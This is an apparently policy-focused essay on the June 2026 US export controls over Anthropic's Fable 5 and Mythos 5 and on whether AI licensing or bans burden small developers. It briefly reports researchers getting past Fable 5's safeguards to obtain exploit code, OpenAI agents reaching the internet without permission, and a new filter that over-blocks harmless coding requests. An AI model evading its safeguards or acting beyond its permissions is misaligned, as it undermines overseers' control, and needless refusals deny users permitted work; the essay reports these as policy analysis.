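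Officials could exempt small chip orders from the export controls because they wanted to keep foreign rivals from training frontier models, which takes tens of thousands of chips. An AI ban could copy that exemption, but it would have to lower the 1,700-chip threshold as training became more efficient.

Encryption controls became hard to defend once foreign programmers could write equally good software. Only a few companies can make AI chips, so the government can probably restrict them for longer. Published weights are more like encryption software, because a foreign lab can release them without asking BIS and an American user can download them in minutes.

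## Who kept access when the US restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department put Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export control, and the company switched both off for all its customers. Two weeks later, the department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, the less restricted version. The public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. No country has banned frontier AI, so this is the closest thing to a real test of the claim that governments and large firms keep their access when the state restricts AI.

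### Anthropic chose the first users

Anthropic limited access before the government did. In early April, it announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. In tests, it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026). Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 40 organizations, only 12 of which it named, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

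Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) revealed that the NSA was one of the unnamed users. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in court at the time that using Anthropic's products threatened national security. British intelligence officials said they had access through their country's AI Security Institute. But Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, which may have slowed it down.

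In April, government agencies had to ask a private company for access to the best AI, so the government was not reserving it for itself. An intelligence service got access before the main agency for civilian cyber defense, and the Treasury was still negotiating. Some officials were so keen to catch up that they drafted guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

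At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, as The Wall Street Journal first reported and an official confirmed to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). Officials worried about misuse, with some reason, because a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. They also worried that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the new organizations without slowing down the government's own use.

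The worry about computing power fits the critics' claim much better than the worry about misuse does. If the report is accurate, officials wanted to keep a defensive tool from other organizations partly to protect the service they received themselves. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The objection does not seem to have lasted long. By early June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, as Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). A source told Reuters that the program had about 100 members, but both figures are well above the original 40.

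### An order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they released a covered model to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. A developer that followed the whole procedure would give access first to the government, then to these partners and then to the public.

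The order includes a disclaimer that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had secured the disclaimer because he thought licensing would let the biggest labs capture their regulator. So the critics' argument against licensing had already influenced the policy.

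The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that redirect most hacking-related requests to an older model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

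Three days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. That afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a license before the company could provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

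The letter's terms would have let Americans keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so it switched the models off for everyone, including American agencies and the largest firms. For two weeks, the letter had much the same effect as an absolute ban on customer use, though nobody seems to have intended this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models were unaffected, so agencies that still had Mythos Preview could perhaps keep using it.

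Most private users lost a model they had been able to use for only three days, and they could go back to the one they had used the week before. Security teams had more to lose. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in both the cybersecurity and tech industries. But a customer can wait 18 days for a model or use an older one. Under a ban that lasted for years, the same customer would fall further behind each time a licensed firm or an exempt agency got something better, and we can't judge from such a short episode how much harm that would do.

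The letter also restricted access, not development. Anthropic could keep training new models, and the license requirement didn't stop its American employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to write code or do research. It did bar their foreign colleagues, which is a serious restriction for a lab that recruits worldwide. A ban like the Sanders–Casar bill would stop the Americans too, so the episode is little guide to who could build powerful AI under such a law.

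### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. The concern was reasonable, because a foreign spy agency could do great damage with a tool as good as Mythos.

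The evidence that Amazon's technique gave anyone such a tool is much weaker. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic obviously wanted to restore access, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

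Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the technical assessment was a job for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government may have had other, secret evidence, but without it a worldwide shutdown looks like an overreaction.

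The two sides also disagree about what happened before the launch. An anonymous official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had gone ahead. An anonymous source close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If the official is right, the government tried to persuade Anthropic before compelling it, which makes the letter easier to defend.

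### The approved list

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter saying that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not cover Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

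The organizations on the list were legally exempt, since nobody needed a license to give them the model. But they were closer to license holders in practice, because officials had approved each one by name and could remove it from the list.

This part of the episode fits the critics' claim best. For five days, agencies and selected firms could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public couldn't use Fable 5, the version with more. Although the original letter was aimed at foreigners, a foreign engineer at one of those firms could use Mythos 5, while an American with a two-person software business could use neither.

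Little is known about how officials chose the organizations. "No one knows how these companies are picked," said John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group. Anthropic described the organizations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. According to Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, a source told Reuters that they included many Fortune 500 companies and many organizations already in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's choices for that project in the spring therefore probably shaped the government's list in June.

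The restrictions hurt foreign users most. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, and that foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access. US officials had worried that some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

An organization left off the list had no obvious way to challenge its exclusion. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the original directive. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers. Many lawyers also doubted that the government had the authority, since the Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet was not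 an export. But lawsuits are slow, and the restriction might end within weeks.

Congress struggled to get answers too. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked who could restore access, what criteria that person would apply, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler told the House committee in July that other departments review license applications but don't necessarily review letters like the one to Anthropic. He confirmed that they had not reviewed this one.

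### Why the controls ended

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the American organizations the government had approved. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on access for its other partners in the US and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 even after the license requirement ended.

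The government also had better access after the dispute than before. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work alongside its evaluators, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Evaluators need such access to judge whether a model is safe, and Anthropic had already worked with them for almost two years. But the commitments don't apply to independent researchers or small security firms, which might also find dangerous flaws.

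Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so ordinary programmers got back a slightly less useful model.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had even less protection under the rules, since they weren't parties to the negotiations.

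### OpenAI's limited release

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to do this before a release. OpenAI agreed. The next day, a few hours before the news about Mythos 5, it offered the model to a small group of partners.

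OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the process more mildly, saying that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and says that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on or shortly before 8 July.

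The table shows who could use which model.

| Dates in 2026 | US agencies | Selected firms | Other US firms | Foreign users | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From early April | Mythos Preview for the NSA and some others, but not CISA | Mythos Preview | None | Mythos Preview for British agencies and some Glasswing partners | None |
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for a few | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
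| 12–26 June | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 26–30 June | Mythos 5, if listed | Mythos 5 | Neither | Neither, except employees of Anthropic and listed organizations | Neither |
| From 1 July | Fable 5; Mythos 5, if listed | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June to the July approval | Preview before launch | About 20 partners | None | — | None |

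Large firms that used AI did well in June. The firms that had to withdraw or hold back a product were Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the biggest AI developers in the world. Critics of AI bans usually overlook this difference and talk about large firms as if they all had the same interests. Small developers faced no new restriction on their own models, though some lost access to a model they were building on.

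Amazon's role also supports the critics. Its chief executive raised a concern with the White House, and the government acted the same day. A small security company that found the same flaw would have struggled to get a reply that quickly.

### The case for letting defenders go first

Supporters of staged access can point out that defending a computer system takes more work than attacking it. An attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to find that flaw, write a repair and install it on every affected machine, which can take weeks. If both get a model like Mythos on the same day, the attacker will often finish first. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explains that Anthropic limited the first release for this reason, and that civilian agencies wanted the model to look for weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system.

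This also gives a reason other than favoritism to start with large firms. Billions of people use software from Apple, Google and Microsoft. When one of these companies repairs its browser or operating system, it protects private users who will never use Mythos. A startup that scanned its own website would mostly protect itself. But size is a poor guide to who needs early access, because by the same reasoning a list should also include volunteers who maintain widely used open-source programs and small utilities that run old equipment.

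I don't think the argument justifies everything that happened in June. It supports the restricted release of Mythos 5 well but gives little reason to keep Fable 5 offline, because its filters already blocked most hacking requests. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders for two weeks.

Officials could give some users a head start without keeping the criteria secret. They might reasonably keep some users' names confidential, since thieves could use a public list to choose which accounts to steal. But they could still publish the conditions for joining the list, a deadline for decisions and a date when the restriction would end, so that an excluded hospital could apply.

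### Was this a licensing system?

Critics on the left and right thought the administration had created the licensing system that its own order disclaimed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. Officials had decided what standards a model must meet, who could have it early and when the company could release it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group friendlier to the administration's technology policy, complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration.

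The description was literally correct for Anthropic while the controls lasted, because the letter of 12 June demanded a license and threatened criminal penalties. OpenAI's case is less clear. No law forbade the company to release GPT-5.6, and it could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the procedure in the executive order. If companies follow the procedure because of that threat, it is voluntary only in a narrow legal sense.

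Some critics saw the June letter as part of the administration's ongoing feud with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The feud may well have made officials less patient. But hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had no such feud with officials and still had to limit its release.

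Others were more hopeful. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order laid the groundwork for a workable mandatory system because it created a government test for when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, called the approved list "a practical interim step" but warned that continued delays could help China catch up.

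Several of the critics also accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic agrees, provided the process is transparent, fair and set out in statute. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

Because no licensing law existed, the June restrictions are weak evidence about how one would work. A law could publish its criteria and let a rejected startup appeal, which would remove some of the unfairness. It could also make applicants pay for months of testing, a cost that nobody on Lutnick's list is known to have faced. The June restrictions do show how officials behave when they have full discretion. They approved American institutions they already trusted, many of them large, and left everyone else to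 wait.

### A framework that only participants can read

On 4 August, the administration presented the voluntary framework to a group of technology companies and told them it would not publish the framework. Only participating companies would know the details, Forlini reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names six of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

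This puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. If a new company had designed Heron, it could ask the government whether the model was covered, but it couldn't read the rules before it made its plans. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry worry that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. They would then risk a letter like Anthropic's without having had the same chance to avoid it. Even so, officials told AI companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

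The reported definition of a covered model burdens small developers less. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it includes only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, although "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. Few startups could afford to train such a model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also says it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. A hobbyist can therefore keep running a downloaded model without permission, while OpenAI has to consider a government review before its next launch. The exclusion also covers Chinese open models, but the administration was still discussing separately whether to restrict Americans' use of them.

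## Do the costs fall on small developers and ordinary users?

The White House framework leaves hobbyists and most startups alone. Critics of AI licensing doubt that a real ban would do the same, because somebody has to pay for the tests, lawyers and delays, and small companies can least afford them. Most of their arguments date from 2023, before any government had restricted a frontier model.

### The critics' argument

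Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can guarantee will never do harm. A regulator who demands safety can therefore allow the public only a narrow service, such as a chatbot, while the full model stays inside the company. The company's staff can retrain the model, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else grows. A rival would have to spend about $100 million on its own model, steal one, or win influence over the licensing board. Howard thinks that board could become the most powerful group in the world. He would regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, instead of development.

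Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. His argument is harder to accept now that labs rely on their own unreleased models and OpenAI's agents have accessed the internet without permission.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject licensing for partly different reasons in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They think governments could not enforce it for long because training keeps getting cheaper. They estimate that Falcon, one of the best open-weight models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. They also expect licensing to leave a handful of companies in charge, which would affect people who never train a model. A flaw in one model would expose thousands of apps at once, and a job applicant might be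 rejected by every employer because they all use the same hiring tool.

The two objections partly conflict, since a law that nobody obeys can't reduce competition much. Both can be true if companies that regulators can easily find obey the law while thieves and foreign labs ignore it. Honest startups would then bear the burden, and the danger would remain. That is plausible for a model as cheap as Falcon, but much less plausible for Heron, because 35,000 chips are hard to hide.

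In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) accept that licensing can protect health and safety, but warn that heavy requirements could be too expensive for small developers and become a "(partial) ban in practice". They also expect a license based on compute to miss small models that perform as well as large ones. This would spare some small developers but leave the risk from those models in place.

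Critics in 2026 were responding to actual restrictions and bills. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* called the June controls on Anthropic's models worse than formal licensing because officials gave no public reasons for them. It predicted that Anthropic would then ask for a licensing law as the milder alternative. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks governments can regulate AI use at home but would struggle to control development at the global frontier.

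These critics describe four ways in which the costs could reach people outside the large labs:

- A license costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one.
- Large companies help write the conditions and favor ones they already meet.
- Regulators refuse to license open-weight models because nobody can recall them.
- Users lose models they would otherwise have had, or pay more for a licensed firm's version.

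An absolute ban could still take away open-weight models and users' access, but it would offer no licenses, so large firms would not gain an advantage by being able to afford one.

### What a license costs a small company

Suppose a license costs $2 million in testing, security and legal fees. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of that revenue on the license, while a startup with $4 million would spend 50%.

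Compliance costs rise with a company's size, since a large company has more products to check. MIT Sloan cites surveys that put the cost of complying with the EU's data protection law at $1.7 million for small and midsize firms and $70 million for larger ones. A midsize firm with $100 million in revenue would spend 1.7% of it on compliance, and a large firm with $10 billion would spend 0.7%. The smaller firm's share is still higher, but only about two and a half times as high.

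Waiting for a license can cost as much as the license itself. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. A ten-person startup with expenses of $2.5 million a year would spend $2.1 million in that time, and might run out of money before the review ended if it had nothing else to sell. A developer that updates its model every month would face repeated waits unless the regulator allowed ordinary changes under the original license. The FDA has begun to explore this for medical devices that use AI.

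Those devices also give some reason for optimism. The FDA had approved 950 of them by August 2024, and annual approvals rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023. Licensing didn't close that market, though it is hard to know how many small companies never tried to enter it.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on compliance costs comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies, small and large, use personal data.

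Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%. The apps that left had about 3.3% of the market, so few users would have missed them.

The apps that nobody launched probably mattered more. Total use of each quarter's new apps fell by 45.3%, almost as much as their number. Janßen and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of new apps also roughly halves the number of successful ones. They estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

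The number of departures is doubtful evidence, because Google was removing old apps at the same time. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that the Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the law took effect, and that Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues also lacked an unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from six distant countries.

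The fall in new apps is more convincing evidence. The number of new apps on Apple's store had also halved by late 2018, although the decline began before the law took effect. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

Small suppliers can also lose customers who want to avoid legal trouble. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, appearing to each site as a French user. They recorded which outside companies the sites used for advertising, hosting and similar services. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites had cut these relationships by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and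 the market became 17% more concentrated.

By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared overall, but advertising, which regulators had criticized most, was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might make the same choice as these websites and prefer a large licensed lab to a startup with an uncertain legal position.

Small firms' profits seem to have suffered more too. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) compared non-EU companies in industries that sold more to European consumers with non-EU companies in industries that sold less. Profits at the exposed technology firms fell by 2.1%, and smaller companies bore most of the burden. The effect faded after about a year, and they don't claim to have proved that the law caused it. Tech Monitor reported larger drops from an earlier version of their work, about 12% for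 small IT firms and 4.6% for large ones. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, found that small and midsize European firms that depended on data fared worst.

Small companies were therefore at a disadvantage under the GDPR, though much of it may have been temporary. An AI license could be a heavier burden, because the applicant has to wait for permission and may need it again for each new model. But the GDPR applies to almost any firm that handles Europeans' data, while an AI licensing law with a high threshold would not apply to most small firms, so the European evidence is a good guide only if the threshold is low.

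### Do the large labs want licensing?

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor called the lobbying for licenses a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Altman had just proposed a licensing agency, and Microsoft's president soon made a similar proposal, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*. Howard objected that many contributors to an influential white paper on licensing had ties to OpenAI or Google. More recently, David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in *Out of Control*.

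A large company can benefit from a costly rule even if it proposes the rule in good faith. Suppose it proposes a security condition that costs every license holder $1 million. If the company keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it recovers the cost once it gains $2 million in sales from rivals that leave the market. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is an increase of 0.02%. Similar incentives exist in medicine. Guha and colleagues cite research that links political spending by doctors' groups to a higher chance of licensing rules.

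Large companies have often opposed AI regulation. According to PYMNTS, IBM and Meta fought New York's AI safety bill, arguing that it would place unworkable burdens on small developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, signed a public letter in 2026 supporting open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and said only that it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities.

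Companies that mainly wanted to shut out small competitors would be unlikely to defend free models. Some of the signers sell chips or cloud computing, so they earn more when more people train and run AI. Regulatory capture is still a serious danger once officials start writing license conditions, because the large labs will know the most about what is feasible. But it doesn't explain as well why people propose bans, since an absolute ban would leave the labs little to influence except its definitions.

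### Laws that exempt small developers

Supporters of regulation reply that a threshold can exempt small developers, as the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small chip orders would have done. California, New York and Illinois have written milder laws for the most powerful models, with no license requirement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports an emerging consensus on this approach.

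California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that the law will cover only a handful of companies. By the earlier estimate, reaching the compute threshold takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the rent would be about $140 million, so a startup that earns $4 million would not reach the threshold by accident. In reply to IBM and Meta, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill, said it would apply only to companies that spend at least $100 million to train frontier models.

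As the bill advanced, California's legislators widened the exemption by raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, and they removed a requirement for independent audits. The critics would have expected pressure from large firms to shift the costs onto small ones instead.

Brookings mentions a worry that a sharp threshold creates a "regulatory cliff", where a company stays just below 10²⁶ operations or arranges its business to keep its revenue under the limit. An exemption can also shrink after the law passes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes a 2026 federal bill that would apply its full licensing system only above very large revenue and spending thresholds. One early analysis warned that the regulator could move those thresholds. Startups would be safer if Congress fixed them in the statute.

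The state laws are good evidence that legislators are willing to spare small developers. We can't learn much from them about the cost of licensing, because publishing a safety framework is far cheaper than convincing a regulator that a model is safe.

### How long would a threshold protect them?

Developers need less compute each year to train a model with the same ability. Narayanan and Kapoor give an older example: training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Language models have improved faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year.

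If the requirement falls to a third of its level each year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ operations after *t* years. The requirement reaches 10²⁴ after 4.2 years. Chips will probably also get faster and cheaper, but the table doesn't account for this.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 29,000 | $140 million |
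| 2 | 1.1×10²⁵ | About 3,200 | $15 million |
| 4 | 1.2×10²⁴ | About 360 | $1.7 million |
| 6 | 1.4×10²³ | About 40 | $190,000 |
| 8 | 1.5×10²² | About 4 | $21,000 |

Within four years, the startup could train the system for almost half its annual revenue. Within eight years, a few hobbyists could split the cost.

Epoch AI's range for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so a hundredfold drop could take anywhere from just under three years to almost eight. The estimate also predates the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic. If efficiency now improves twice as fast as Epoch AI's central estimate, the drop would take a little over two years. But a ban that stopped the labs' research would slow the trend, especially if it restricted work on algorithms.

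As training gets cheaper, lawmakers will have to choose between preserving the ban and preserving the exemption for small developers. Under a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations, small developers would stay exempt, but in about four years they could lawfully build systems as capable as those the law now forbids. A ban based on capability, like the Sanders–Casar bill's ban on systems with listed traits, would eventually criminalize a training run that costs $1.7 million. Lowering the compute limit each year would have the same effect.

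According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, objected that its fixed threshold would go out of date. It could cover routine work as large training runs became common, and miss smaller models that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training.

Supporters can still offer small developers several years of freedom, and longer for abilities that are further away. If the first superintelligence took 10²⁸ operations and the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, it would take more than eight years to reach 10²⁴.

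How fair the eventual burden is depends on who could get a license in the meantime. Under an absolute ban, the startup would lose the right to build something that no large lab could lawfully build either. The critics are right about a licensed ban, under which the large labs might have been selling such a system for four years while the startup still needed permission to reproduce old technology.

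### Open-weight models

A law that stopped companies from publishing new weights would immediately affect startups that adapt other companies' models, long before those startups could afford to train a frontier model. It would also affect hobbyists, for whom training a 70-billion-parameter model at home became possible with free software that Howard's company Answer.AI released in 2024, according to Willison (2024).

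A cautious regulator would hesitate to license an open-weight release, because users can remove a model's safeguards with further training. Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that expectation is correct, even a narrow law against dangerous abilities would soon stop the release of the best open-weight models.

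A clinic might run an open-weight model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. Under most proposals it could probably keep that model, but to use a better one it would have to send the records to a licensed company and pay for each use. The company could raise its prices or withdraw the service, and the clinic would have no copy of the better model to run itself.

Howard thinks open models also make society safer because many more experts can look for threats, and he compares them to open-source programs such as Linux. Outsiders do find flaws that a company's own staff miss. But nobody can yet reliably remove a dangerous ability from a model's weights the way a volunteer can repair a faulty line in Linux.

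A liability law could end open releases without banning them. Howard argued in 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison, that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could create them. A company that gives its model away has no income from it to pay for insurance.

### Could users go to prison?

Most AI laws and bills punish developers. Among private users, even the Ban Act threatens only those who knowingly keep a banned model's weights.

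The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, was in one way a greater threat to private users. It would have prohibited imports of AI technology developed in China, however weak or harmless. Willful violations would have carried the penalties in export control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill, which has not become law, contained no clear exception for private downloads, so a student who downloaded the weights of DeepSeek-R1 might have counted as an importer.

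Hawley's bill fits the critics' pattern better than the Ban Act does. American labs could have kept building models of any power and would have faced less foreign competition, while the student would have risked prison for using a weaker model. But Hawley wanted to cut technological ties with China rather than stop dangerous AI, and his bill would also have barred American companies from joint AI research with Chinese companies.

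Lawmakers could ban a model without threatening its users by limiting criminal penalties to people who train, sell or publish it, and letting everyone else delete their copies without punishment. This would leave some copies in circulation, but investigators would have trouble finding those anyway.

### What users would lose and gain

A ban would harm most people mainly through worse products rather than fines. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, opposes the Ban Act because it expects more capable AI to speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Users were without Fable 5 for only 18 days, but the harm from a long ban could grow every year. Much of it would go unnoticed, because people wouldn't know which medicines would have been invented without the ban, just as they don't know which apps would have been launched without the GDPR.

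In return, users would get protection that they can't buy for themselves. Supporters of a ban think superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who have never used AI. When US agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $13 million. Suppose a ban costs a user $500 a year in lost services. As a rough estimate, the user is better off by that standard if the ban reduces their chance of dying that year by more than 500 ÷ 13,000,000, or about 1 in 26,000.

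Anyone who shares the supporters' fears will think a working ban easily passes this test. ITIF would disagree, because it considers many of the worst risks speculative and expects China to keep developing advanced AI. If China built the same system, an American ban would reduce the danger much less. Deaths that better AI could have prevented would also count against the ban.

Users could benefit in less dramatic ways too. Fewer criminals would have a tool that finds flaws in hospital and bank software. Licensing can also improve quality. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which services got better after governments began licensing previously unregulated health workers.

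A ban without licenses could protect some small companies from large ones. A startup that builds a legal research tool on an existing model risks losing its customers whenever a lab releases a model that can do the same work without the tool. If today's models stayed in use but nobody could release a better one, the startup would have more time to improve its product and find customers.

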